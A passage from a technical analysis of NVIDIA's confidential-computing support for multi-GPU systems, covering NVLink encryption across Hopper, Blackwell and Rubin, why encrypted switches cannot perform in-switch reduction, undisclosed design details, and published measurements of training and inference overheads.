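The reply's third point, the weakest of the three, is that a tap might disturb the signal and cause errors or slower transfers that the customer might notice. A customer who rents a server with the tap already in place has no earlier measurements to compare with. A well-made tap could also regenerate the signal and pass on a clean copy. Even if the customer notices a problem, the attacker may already have a copy of the weights.

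Speed is the best explanation for the lack of encryption. The reply describes the mode as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". NVIDIA's announcement lists "NV Link encryption removed" among the changes, which suggests that an earlier version encrypted the traffic. A user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* had heard that encryption on Hopper had "huge overheads". Hopper's NVLink apparently lacks the built-in encryption circuits that NVIDIA says Blackwell has, so the earlier version would have needed a slower method, perhaps the GPU's copy engines. NVIDIA hasn't said how much faster the mode is without encryption.

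NVIDIA has been less candid elsewhere. In the same announcement, it tells customers that confidential computing requires no trade-off between performance and security. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, which contradicts their description of Protected PCIe mode a few pages earlier. Their list of "basic physical attacks" includes interposers on PCIe and memory connections but not on NVLink. A customer who knows only the general claims could easily think that Hopper encrypts traffic between GPUs.

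### Blackwell's multi-GPU mode

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell's multi-GPU CC mode encrypts NVLink and lets an operator assign up to eight GPUs to one CVM. NVIDIA's confidential containers, a packaged system for running protected AI programs, are more restrictive. Their *Release Notes* require every GPU on the server to be in CC mode and, in multi-GPU operation, to be assigned to the same CVM. A customer of that system who needs four GPUs therefore has to take the whole server.

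NVIDIA described the mode before customers could use it. The white paper, dated August 14, 2025, presents it as currently supported. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580.65.06, from the same month, list Blackwell only with one GPU per CVM and call that limit temporary. The release notes should take precedence because they specify which software works. A forum user with eight GPUs in a CVM reported that NVLink didn't appear at all, and the reply promised support in a later release.

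The mode probably arrived in late 2025 or very early 2026. To use it, the operator has to change a Fabric Manager setting, the partition rail policy, from "greedy" to "symmetric". NVIDIA (2026) lists this setting as added on November 13, 2025 in the revision history of its Fabric Manager guide. Nertney's deployment guide first covered Blackwell on January 7, 2026, and the April edition lists the B200 in multi-GPU mode. The forum user confirmed in a later, undated post that eight B200s worked with driver 590 "and full NVLink encryption". NVIDIA's confidential containers supported the B200 in this mode from version 1.0.0 and added the B300 in version 1.1.0.

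The user's report is good evidence that the mode runs. It doesn't show that the wires carry only ciphertext, because software inside the CVM can't observe what crosses them. The groups that have tested Blackwell in this mode measured its speed, but checking the encryption would require a tap on the board and, ideally, NVIDIA's description of the format.

The trust boundary moved with Blackwell, where Fabric Manager runs on the host or in a separate maintenance virtual machine. The operator, whom the customer doesn't trust, therefore controls the routes between the customer's GPUs. If the packets were in plaintext, the operator could send a copy elsewhere and read it. Because traffic between the GPUs is encrypted, the operator can delay, drop or count packets but can't read them. Nertney's instruction that operators set the security mode on each NVSwitch chip applies only to Hopper.

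Verma and Drean describe the same change, with NVSwitch inside the trust boundary on Hopper and outside it on Blackwell. A customer has to trust twelve chips and all the wiring between them on Hopper, but only eight GPUs on Blackwell. Moving the switches outside the boundary improves security but prevents them from helping with calculations.

### Why a switch can't add encrypted numbers

A switch can forward an encrypted packet by reading only its address, but adding ciphertexts from several GPUs doesn't produce the encrypted sum of their data.

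A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose two GPUs want the sum of 3 and 5, written with four bits each. Each GPU combines its number with its own keystream by XOR:

| | Number | Keystream | What the switch receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPU | 0011 (3) | 0101 | 0110 (6) |
| Second GPU | 0101 (5) | 0110 | 0011 (3) |

The switch adds 6 and 3 and gets 9, or 1001 in binary. A GPU gets 12 if it removes the first keystream from this sum, 15 if it removes the second, and 10 if it removes both. The correct answer is 8. The keystreams don't cancel out because addition carries digits from one position to the next, while XOR treats each position separately.

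Real activations and gradients are even harder for the switch to add when encrypted, because they are usually floating-point numbers, in which some bits hold the exponent. The switch would have to compare the exponents and line up the digits before adding, but it can't read either.

Blackwell's CC mode turns off multicast and in-switch reduction. Verma and Drean attribute this to the switch being outside the trust boundary. That explanation is clearly right for reduction, but multicast only copies packets, so the explanation holds there only if each pair of GPUs uses a separate key or if NVIDIA chose not to support group keys.

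Hopper complicates this explanation. Its switches handle plaintext inside the trust boundary, so they could in principle do both multicast and reduction. Verma and Drean think this partly explains why Hopper loses less speed than Blackwell when several GPUs work together. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list multicast as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too. NCCL normally sets up in-switch reduction through the same functions, so reduction was probably also unavailable on Hopper, at least with that driver. Verma and Drean used a newer driver, and NVIDIA may have restored multicast support by then. Hopper customers should check whether NCCL is using the switches for reduction.

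### What the loss costs eight GPUs in traffic

Without help from the switch, GPUs often perform an all-reduce in a ring. Suppose eight GPUs each hold a full set of gradients of size S and all need the total:

1. Each GPU cuts its data into eight equal slices.
2. It sends one slice to the next GPU in the ring, which adds its own version of that slice and passes the sum on. After seven such steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one slice.
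3. The GPUs pass the finished slices around the ring for another seven steps, until all of them have everything.

Each GPU sends one-eighth of S in each of the 14 steps, for a total of 1.75 × S. With N GPUs, each sends 2(N − 1)/N × S.

With in-switch reduction, each GPU sends its contributions to the switch, which adds them up and returns the sums. In the ideal case, a GPU sends S once and receives S once. For a model with 70 billion weights and two-byte gradients, S is 140 GB, and the amounts per GPU are:

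| | Sent, GPUs only | Received, GPUs only | Sent, switch helps | Received, switch helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (reduce-scatter) | 122.5 GB | 122.5 GB | 122.5 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Distributing (all-gather) | 122.5 GB | 122.5 GB | 17.5 GB | 122.5 GB |
| Both (all-reduce) | 245 GB | 245 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB |

At NVLink 5's full speed of 900 GB/s in each direction, the ring takes at least 0.27 seconds and the switch at least 0.16 seconds. Real software may send slightly more data than the ideal amount.

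The switch reduces traffic in only one direction during each phase. GPUs don't have to receive partial sums while the switch is adding, and they send each slice once instead of seven times while it is distributing. NVLink carries data both ways at once, so a program that performs only one of these phases at a time may finish no sooner. An all-reduce gets faster because it can overlap the two phases, which mainly use opposite directions. Fully sharded training gathers weights and adds up gradients as separate operations, so it may lose less from the restriction than ordinary data parallelism.

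The volume of data hardly matters when a model generates text. If a model's activations have 8,192 two-byte values per token and eight requests run at once, each all-reduce handles about 131 KB. In a ring, each GPU sends 229 KB, which takes only a quarter of a microsecond at full speed. The ring's 14 steps are a bigger problem, because each one can add a fixed delay. With tensor parallelism, these delays recur twice in every layer for every token. NCCL can also combine values in a tree, which takes fewer steps.

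GPUs also have to do the additions themselves, which uses cores that could be running the model. Expert parallelism loses less because it mostly sends different tokens to different GPUs, so the switch has little to add or copy.

Software can make the loss larger than necessary. Some programs combine several operations into one fast kernel that uses multicast for a small part of its work. If multicast is unavailable, the program may run slower, separate kernels instead. Verma and Drean report that NVIDIA changed one such kernel in SGLang to use ordinary shared GPU memory, so it also runs in CC mode. They recommend the same approach for other programs.

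### Ways to keep in-switch reduction

A designer who wants both encryption and in-switch reduction could use hop-by-hop encryption, which gives the switch the keys. The switch could then decrypt the values, add them and encrypt the total before sending it back. Each switch chip would need secure boot, attestation and its own encryption hardware, and an attacker who took over its firmware could change the sums as well as read the data. Customers already have to trust the switches in Hopper systems, so this design would extend Hopper's approach by encrypting the links.

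Blackwell omits the function instead, which keeps the switch simple but leaves the GPUs with the extra traffic. This seems the better choice for a customer who mainly wants to protect weights, because it loses only a limited amount of speed, whereas a compromised switch with keys could expose the model.

Masking could let an untrusted switch add numbers that it can't read. Each GPU adds a secret random mask to its value, using whole numbers that wrap around to 0 at a fixed limit. With a limit of 16, a GPU that holds 3 might add the mask 9 and send 12. Another holds 5, adds the mask 14 and gets 19, which wraps around to 3, so it sends 3. The switch adds 12 and 3 to get 15. Both GPUs have the sum of the masks, 23, which wraps around to 7. They subtract 7 from 15 to get 8, the sum of 3 and 5.

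The GPUs would need fresh masks for every message, which they could generate from shared keys. They could choose masks that mostly cancel, leaving the receivers only one to remove. The masks must not cancel completely, because the switch would then produce the plaintext total. Gradient totals are especially sensitive because a record of them can help a thief reproduce the training.

A serious practical problem with masking is that floating-point numbers don't wrap around, so the GPUs would have to convert them to integers with enough bits to cover both very small and very large values. If each 16-bit value became a 32-bit integer, every GPU would send 2 × S through the switch, more than the 1.75 × S it sends around the ring. With 24-bit integers it would send 1.5 × S, only 14% less than around the ring.

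Masking also doesn't protect integrity. If a malicious switch adds 1 to a masked total, the unmasked total is too high by 1. An ordinary AES-GCM tag can't detect this because the switch is supposed to change the data. The GPUs would need a tag that the switch could add up along with the values. NVIDIA hasn't announced such a scheme, and it looks less practical than either alternative for training at full speed.

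### Rubin's rack-wide domain

For the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA advertises a single security domain covering 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and "interconnects". According to its technical description of the platform, NVLink encryption protects traffic between GPUs, and NVLink-C2C encryption protects traffic between a CPU and its GPUs and between CPUs. PCIe devices use IDE and TDISP.

Encrypting the CPU's links could be as important as extending NVLink encryption to the whole rack. NVLink-C2C carries 900 GB/s each way on Vera Rubin, about 90 times as fast as software encryption on a B200. It also lets the GPU use the CPU's memory as if it were its own. If this works in confidential mode without bounce buffers, operators could keep optimizer state in CPU memory without the delays that Blackwell customers face. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" but gives no measurement of a confidential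 Rubin rack. Vera is NVIDIA's first rack CPU to support confidential computing; the company's comparison marks the feature as "NA" for Grace.

In an eight-GPU HGX server, one CVM has an encrypted session with every GPU. An NVL72 rack contains many separate computers, each with its own operating system, so a single ordinary virtual machine can't manage the whole rack. The "single" environment presumably consists of many CVMs that attest to one another and then let their GPUs share NVLink keys. NVIDIA hasn't explained how a new CVM joins the group, or what happens to the keys when a CVM fails.

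NVIDIA also hasn't said whether in-switch reduction works with encryption. It promotes the two features in separate passages. Each tray of NVLink 6 switches can perform 14.4 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second, and the switches can run parts of an all-reduce, reduce-scatter or all-gather. NVIDIA says this cuts all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and speeds up tensor-parallel work by up to 20%. The 50% figure fits the arithmetic above. In a ring of 72 GPUs, each GPU sends 1.97 × S, so sending S once saves 49%.

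Both features can work together only if the switches hold keys or NVIDIA uses something like masking. The published details suggest that Rubin's switches stay outside the trust boundary, as on Blackwell:

- NVIDIA lists CPUs, GPUs and network cards among the parts that customers can attest, but not switches. For Hopper it explicitly included them.
- Technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack is running, and software reroutes traffic around a missing switch. If switches held keys, each replacement would have to pass attestation and receive new keys during a job.

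This evidence is thin, because a marketing description can easily omit a component and "interconnects" could include the switches. If the switches are outside the trust boundary, a confidential Rubin rack loses a feature that NVIDIA credits with up to a 20% gain, which makes "near-native" performance doubtful for some tensor-parallel work. If they are inside it, customers have to trust every switch chip. Each switch tray has four, so a rack with nine trays, like the previous generation, would have 36. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether the switches are inside the boundary and request an all-reduce measurement with encryption on.

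The software that turns on the rack-wide mode is equally hard to identify. NVIDIA's product page describes Rubin as supported but names no driver or firmware version. Nertney's April 2026 guide covers only Hopper and Blackwell, and the newest system in the confidential containers notes is the HGX B300. The Fabric Manager guide's revision history mentions driver release 620 in its September 2026 entry, but only for a change in how operators install Fabric Manager for fourth-generation NVSwitch chips, which are older than Rubin's.

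NVIDIA hasn't named anyone who runs a Rubin rack with confidential mode on. In July 2026, it called Vera Rubin the foundation of an expanded partnership between Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral, but didn't mention confidential computing. On its product page, NVIDIA lists several users of its confidential computing, including Dell and SpaceXAI, which it links to Blackwell GPUs. It also says its GPUs will support Apple's Private Cloud Compute, but doesn't specify the generation. Some customers may use the mode privately, but there is no public example to evaluate.

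A newer product, Confidential Bare Metal, may matter more to companies that train the largest models. NVIDIA introduced it on October 21, 2026, and Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for frontier AI developers to run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by others. "Bare metal" means the customer uses the whole machine without the provider's hypervisor. NVIDIA says the AI lab operates and checks the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. Omitting the hypervisor removes one powerful piece of the provider's software, but the provider's staff can still reach the boards and cables. NVIDIA doesn't explain on its product page whether this option encrypts NVLink on every generation it supports, or who controls the switches.

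### What NVIDIA hasn't published

In its public documents, NVIDIA says that Blackwell and Rubin encrypt NVLink but doesn't explain how. Several missing details affect how much a customer can rely on the encryption.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Packet format | The length of the tag determines how hard forgery is. The format also determines what a listener can learn from readable headers. |
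| Key distribution | Someone who can interfere with the key exchange might insert their own device between two GPUs. |
| Who shares a key | Eight GPUs form 28 pairs. With a separate key for each pair, one stolen key exposes much less than a key shared by the whole group. |
| Key replacement | NVIDIA's documented limits and settings concern transfers between CPU and GPU. NVLink carries far more data. |
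| Protection against replay | Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how counters stop replay between CPU and GPU, but not how NVLink handles packets that take different routes. |
| Role of the switch | Fabric Manager's place on the host suggests encryption from GPU to GPU, but NVIDIA hasn't published a specification that confirms it. |

Key distribution is probably the most important of these. On an HGX server, the simplest method would be for the driver in the CVM to create the keys and send them to each GPU over its existing encrypted session. The host would carry only ciphertext, and a GPU that failed attestation would never receive a key. Anyone who broke into the CVM could steal the NVLink keys, but they could probably read the weights anyway.

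Alternatively, the GPUs could agree on keys directly over NVLink. Each would then have to verify the other's identity and confirm that it belongs to the same customer. Checking only the certificate would not be enough, because a malicious operator who controls the routes might be able to connect one of the customer's GPUs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU that the operator bought.

NVIDIA may well have solved all of this, and it may share the details with large customers under confidentiality agreements. PCI-SIG's members can read the full IDE specification, which is where Intel employees found the three flaws described earlier. Outside researchers can't examine NVLink encryption this way until NVIDIA publishes the design or somebody reverse-engineers it.

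## Measured cost in training and inference

NVIDIA hasn't explained how its NVLink encryption works, but anyone with access to a Blackwell server can time it. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published measurements from B200s, and Verma and Drean published theirs from B300s, with H200s for comparison. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) adds results from B300s, mostly for inference.

All three groups benefit commercially if customers believe that the overhead is low. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, serves models from confidential hardware, as do Confidential.ai, where Asad and Grunseid work, and Phala, where Yin and Wang work. NVIDIA, which has published its own inference results, has the same interest because it sells the GPUs. Tinfoil nevertheless reported some of the largest losses, which makes its figures more credible, although it also advertises its skill at reducing such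 losses.

### Encrypted NVLink by itself

Asad and Grunseid ran their NVLink tests on four B200s. The direct-copy speeds below are their figures divided by 12, for reasons given after the table.

| Test | CC off | CC on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 764 GB/s | 673 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by copy engine | 774 GB/s | 690 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by GPU cores | 782 GB/s | 641 GB/s | −18% |
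| Write by GPU cores | 716 GB/s | 585 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce with NCCL | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all with NCCL | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Short write, time taken | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The paper's GB/s figures are almost certainly sums over all pairs of GPUs. It gives 9,170 GB/s for the first unencrypted read, ten times what one GPU can send over NVLink 5. Four GPUs form 12 pairs if each direction counts separately, and dividing by 12 gives a plausible 764 GB/s per pair. Summing over the pairs doesn't affect the percentages.

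Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for both NCCL tests, but their own speeds imply 16% for the all-reduce and 13% for the all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other. They repeat the 10% figure in their text and explain that NCCL hides some of the overhead by overlapping transfers. The corrected figures give little support for this explanation, because the 16% all-reduce loss is close to the loss for copies by GPU cores.

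The NCCL speeds are also far below what the links can carry. The test probably averaged over small and large messages, in which case the 16% includes some of the fixed delay as well as the lost bandwidth.

For most messages, the fixed delay from encryption matters more than the lost bandwidth. Encryption makes a short write take 10.8 microseconds longer, and at the copy engines' read speeds it adds about 0.18 microseconds per megabyte. A message therefore has to reach about 60 MB before the lost bandwidth adds as much time as the fixed delay. GPUs often send gradients in pieces of at least that size, but the activations they exchange when a model generates text are hundreds of times smaller.

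Verma and Drean got very similar results on eight B300s. Large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth, and messages of up to 1 MB took 10 to 15 microseconds longer. In their tests, eight H200s also slowed down in confidential mode, even though H200s don't encrypt NVLink traffic in that mode. Large transfers kept 94% of their bandwidth, and small messages took 9 to 13 microseconds longer.

Hopper has nearly the same delay without encrypting NVLink traffic, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that NVIDIA's firmware does in CC mode each time the GPUs start a joint operation, but they couldn't confirm this because the firmware is closed-source. Part of the delay may come from slower kernel launches, which take 12 to 19 microseconds longer on Blackwell in CC mode. If so, CUDA graphs would remove some of the delay.

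The comparison also suggests that encryption itself takes only about 5% of bandwidth, if Blackwell would have lost the other 6% anyway, as Hopper does. A 16-byte tag on every 256-byte packet would take about 6%, so the tags could explain nearly all of encryption's share. The estimate is rough because the two generations differ in other ways.

Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s inside a confidential virtual machine. They ran no comparison with CC mode off, so the figure shows only that fast traffic between GPUs works in CC mode. When NVLink was disabled, NCCL fell back to an ordinary network protocol at about 10 MB/s, roughly 50,000 times slower. If a confidential training job is unexpectedly slow, the operator should first check that NVLink is on.

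### Training on eight GPUs

Two of the groups trained models in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid used eight B200s and Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large training jobs. They tested a dense model with 41 billion weights, split by tensor parallelism, and a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion, split by expert parallelism. Both models are in-house, and Asad and Grunseid don't report how many times they ran each test.

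Verma and Drean fine-tuned two public models with NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel. They tried full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They ran each test once with CC mode on and once with it off, and took the median speed, typically over 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up.

The groups also report their results differently. Asad and Grunseid give the increase in the time per step, while Verma and Drean give the loss of throughput, which is always the smaller number. A job that takes twice as long has lost only 50% of its throughput. The table converts each result to both measures:

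| Source | Model | GPUs | Method | Longer steps | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense | 8 B200 | Training, bf16 | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense | 8 B200 | Training, FP8 | 24% | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture of experts | 8 B200 | Training | 11% | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | Full fine-tuning | 27% | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300 | LoRA | 42% | 30% |
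| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | Full fine-tuning | 22% | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200 | LoRA | 48% | 32% |

Asad and Grunseid report in their summary that CC mode slows training by 10 to 13%, but that range leaves out their result for FP8, an 8-bit number format. The FP8 result is odd because FP8 normally makes training faster than bf16, a 16-bit format, but here it was slower even with CC mode off, at 14.5 seconds per step against 13.95. With CC mode on, FP8 took 18.0 seconds per step and bf16 took 15.8.

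Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger FP8 loss to communication taking up a greater share of a shorter step, but this can't be right because their FP8 steps were longer. A likelier cause is the method they used, delayed scaling, which tracks the largest values in each layer so that they fit into eight bits. This adds many small operations and exchanges, and CC mode adds a fixed overhead to each. Until someone repeats the test with a well-tuned FP8 setup, the 24% loss is weak evidence about FP8 in general.

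### Why the losses differ so much

Asad and Grunseid attribute their training overhead entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. Verma and Drean's results make this doubtful as a general explanation. Their H200s, which didn't encrypt NVLink, lost about as much throughput as their B300s, which did. The two systems ran different models, so the comparison is loose, but it's hard to see how NVLink encryption could be the main reason the B300s slowed down when the H200s slowed about as much without it.

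The LoRA results also suggest that encrypted traffic is not the main source of overhead. LoRA exchanges far fewer gradients than full fine-tuning because it trains so few weights, but it lost more performance on both systems. It does less arithmetic per step while launching many of the same kernels, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

Fixed overheads probably also explain most of the gap between the two groups. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took about 14 seconds per step, long enough for the CPU to queue work well before the GPUs needed it, so slow launches caused no delay. Verma and Drean's Llama runs used a recipe for SQuAD, a collection of short reading-comprehension questions, so each step probably involved much less work. When little work is queued, the GPUs have to wait for each slow launch.

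Megatron is also more heavily tuned for this kind of job than a general fine-tuning program. Training a large model from scratch should give results closer to Asad and Grunseid's, at least on one server. For fine-tuning with short texts, Verma and Drean's figures are the better guide.

### A simple cost model

The increase in the time per step is roughly

**e × c + f**

where e is the share of an ordinary step that the GPUs spend waiting for communication, c is how much longer that communication takes in CC mode, and f is the fixed costs that hold up the GPUs, as a share of the ordinary step. Communication that happens while the GPUs are busy calculating doesn't count toward e, as long as it still finishes in time. Asad and Grunseid use a similar model with two terms, one for commands from the CPU and one for NVLink traffic.

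Each of the eight B200s training the paper's 41-billion-weight model in bf16 performed 627 trillion operations per second during each 13.95-second step. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a step processed roughly 280,000 tokens. The paper doesn't give the model's dimensions, but 48 layers with 8,192 values per token would come to about 41 billion weights.

1. Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer, or 192 for all 48 layers. At two bytes per value, 280,000 tokens make a total of 881 GB to add up.
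2. In a ring of eight, each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount, 1,540 GB. At the speeds measured for writes by GPU cores, this takes 2.15 seconds without encryption and 2.64 seconds with it.
3. If none of this overlaps with calculation, e is 2.15/13.95, or 15.4%, and c is 22%.
4. If the program works through the batch in pieces of 8,000 tokens, it performs about 6,700 all-reduces. At 12 microseconds extra for each, f is 0.6%.

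The predicted increase is 4%, but the measured increase is 13%. Encryption and the fixed delay are not enough to explain this result unless the GPUs spend far more time communicating than the estimate assumes. With c at 22%, e would have to be almost 60% to produce the measured increase.

The missing part could be the loss of in-switch reduction, which CC mode turns off on Blackwell. With in-switch reduction, each GPU ideally sends only 881 GB.

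| | Encryption only | Encryption and loss of in-switch reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, CC off | 2.15 s | 1.23 s |
| Communication, CC on | 2.64 s | 2.64 s |
| Waiting share (e) | 15.4% | 8.8% |
| Slower communication (c) | 22% | 114% |
| Fixed costs (f) | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Predicted increase per step | 4% | 11% |

The second prediction is close to the measured 13%, but it's valid only if the run with CC mode off used in-switch reduction, and Asad and Grunseid don't say whether it did. Their separate all-reduce test gives some reason to doubt it. On four GPUs, losing in-switch reduction should slow an all-reduce by about half before any encryption, but they measured a total slowdown of only 19%. If the training runs didn't use in-switch reduction either, some other overhead must account for the remaining nine percentage points.

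NCCL lets users turn off in-switch reduction, so a third run with both CC mode and in-switch reduction off would separate the slowdown from encryption from the slowdown from losing in-switch reduction. It would also show how much speed a future design could recover by supporting in-switch reduction in CC mode.

The model also fits light steps, where f dominates. Suppose a one-second fine-tuning step needs 15,000 kernel launches, and the GPUs must wait for each one. On a B300, a launch takes about 19 microseconds longer in CC mode, so f is 28%, even if the GPUs exchange no data. The example is invented, but it shows how a short step can lose more than a long one that sends a thousand gigabytes over NVLink.

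### The 41-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California measured a much larger slowdown in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. In their tests, encrypting traffic between four Hopper GPUs made a training step 8.7 times as long on average across six models. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model with about 1.5 billion weights, the step took 41.6 times as long with four GPUs and 81.8 times as long with eight.

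The researchers tested an imitation of an encrypted multi-GPU system, because NVIDIA had no driver at the time that encrypted traffic among several GPUs in one virtual machine. They wrote their own programs to encrypt and check the data on the GPUs' ordinary cores, and ran these before and after each transfer. No customer has ever used this system, and it differs from both Hopper, which sends NVLink traffic in plaintext, and Blackwell, which has built-in encryption.

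Several features of the test made the slowdown worse:

- Each GPU in a ring has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at every step. With four GPUs, Lee and colleagues count 12 such operations per all-reduce, including the checks at both ends.
- PyTorch starts exchanging gradients before the backward pass is over, in many separate pieces. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per training step, and so 1,704 cryptographic operations.
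- Computing the authentication tag is slow on GPU cores, even though the group split the data into chunks to run some of the work in parallel.
- Memory limits left room for only one text at a time on each GPU, so there was very little calculation to set against the communication.

Training times with the imitation were within 16% of those on a real H100 in CC mode. The comparison used one GPU, so it tested only the path between CPU and GPU.

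Without encryption, communication took at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's step. For the step to become 41.6 times as long, c in the model above would have to be about 1,560, compared with 0.22 for Blackwell's built-in encryption. The paper is good evidence that software encryption of NVLink would be far too slow to be practical with ordinary settings, and it helps explain why NVIDIA left it out on Hopper. It is almost no use for estimating the slowdown a Blackwell customer should expect.

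Lee and colleagues changed a PyTorch setting so that each all-reduce carried up to 400 MB of gradient data. This cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 to about 3. Fewer, larger transfers should also help on Blackwell, where each one has a fixed overhead, though the gain will be much smaller. But very large transfers leave less opportunity to communicate during the backward pass.

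They also tested fully sharded training on two GPUs, which took 21% longer with their encryption. It used only five collectives per step, so it incurred the fixed overhead far less often.

### Inference

Early inference tests used single GPUs, so they involved no NVLink traffic. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports performance losses below 7% for typical requests and almost none for large models with long texts. Results from Blackwell vary far more, mainly because of software.

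| Source | Model and GPUs | Software | Requests at once | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, HGX B300 | SGLang, patched | 4–256 | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 8 B200 | SGLang, patched | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 4 B200 | SGLang, patched | 32 | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, 1 B200 | SGLang, unpatched | 16–64 | 34–39% |
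| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, 8 B300 | vLLM, unmodified | 1–32 | 30–48% |
| Yin and Wang | Several, B300 | vLLM, default settings | Varied | 1–28% |

The first row comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which advertises 98% of normal performance. Only two of its 14 throughput results reach that level, and the average loss is just under 4%. NVIDIA ran its comparison without SGLang's symmetric-memory option, which can speed up communication between GPUs. If that option would have made the system without CC mode faster, the loss from CC mode is larger than the table shows.

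Asad and Grunseid's results for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, are the most carefully repeated. They ran the main test on eight GPUs in two sessions, with five runs per mode in each. The low loss depends on long answers. The loss rose to about 14% when they cut the answer from 2,048 tokens to 256, though they ran that test only once and single runs varied by about two points.

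The slowdown comes from the all-reduce during prompt processing, which moves activations for all the prompt's tokens together and makes the GPUs wait. When the model generates its answer, each all-reduce is tiny, and reading weights from memory takes most of the time. A longer answer therefore spreads the delay from the prompt over more tokens.

The throughput lost to confidential computing also depends on how many GPUs share each layer. For MiniMax, four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, with half the confidential-computing overhead. Verma and Drean saw the same trend with Kimi K2.6, where confidential computing reduced single-request throughput by 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight. If a model fits on four GPUs, an operator with eight may do better to run two copies than to split one copy across all eight.

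For very long prompts, Asad and Grunseid recommend avoiding tensor parallelism in the attention layers. In a model that used it, the loss grew from 9% at 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. In a different model run without it, the loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ, but the opposite trends are what one would expect if the encrypted all-reduce is responsible.

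The much larger losses on unmodified software come mostly from the scheduler waiting for small copies, a problem that worker threads solve. Yin and Wang found a simpler partial fix in vLLM. On one B300, CC mode cut the output of a 27-billion-parameter model from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second. Turning off asynchronous scheduling, which normally speeds up vLLM, raised the output to 4,104. That is still 9% lower than without CC mode, but the fix requires changing one setting instead of writing new code. Each figure comes from a single run on borrowed hardware.

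Yin and Wang also got around the limit of about 10 GB/s for copies from the CPU by using several CUDA contexts to copy data to the same GPU in parallel. The limit applies to each context, which is a program's session on the GPU. Using several contexts raised the speed on a B300 from 11 to 34 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid's tests had suggested that only adding GPUs could increase total speed, but those tests used several threads in one context. With parallel contexts and other changes, Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model in 8.4 seconds, compared with 287 seconds using vLLM's default method.

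### The reported 61% loss from missing multicast

One widely repeated figure is much worse than any of the patched results. According to gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, turning off NVSwitch multicast made Qwen3.5-397B 61% slower in SGLang. The article is AI-generated and attributes the number to a GitHub ticket that the cloud company Verda filed and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis publicized. It gives no ticket number, GPU count or batch size, and doesn't specify whether the 61% refers to throughput or latency.

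Verda's figure is plausible. NVIDIA says an all-reduce across eight GPUs takes two communication steps with multicast and 14 with a ring, and that multicast can be nearly three times as fast, especially for small messages. Verda also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since it sells confidential computing on B200s and B300s.

But NVIDIA tested the same model in the same program with multicast off, using the patched SGLang kernel that works without multicast, and lost at most 7.5%. Unpatched SGLang probably switched to slower kernels, which would account for most of the 61%. gentic.news is probably wrong that no software change can help. Until the original ticket can be checked, the 61% figure is best treated as a report of one bad configuration.

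### From eight GPUs to thousands

Companies train the largest models on thousands of GPUs, but there seems to be no public measurement of confidential training on more than eight. The eight-GPU results partly apply to larger clusters. Tensor parallelism normally stays inside one server, so its overhead should remain about the same when a company adds servers, provided each one does the same work as before.

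The main unknown is the overhead of encrypting traffic between servers, which neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested. Because GPUDirect RDMA is blocked, the CPU has to encrypt this traffic in software. Lee and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

Suppose many servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model on different text, with eight GPUs per copy. The gradients take up 82 GB at two bytes each, so each GPU holds 10.25 GB of them. In a large ring, each GPU sends nearly twice that, about 20.5 GB. A ConnectX-8 card can send this in 0.2 seconds, while the path through the CPU takes about 2 seconds at 10 GB/s.

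| Work per server | Step, CC off | Step, CC on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280,000 tokens | 14.2 s | 17.9 s | 26% |
| 70,000 tokens | 3.7 s | 6.0 s | 63% |

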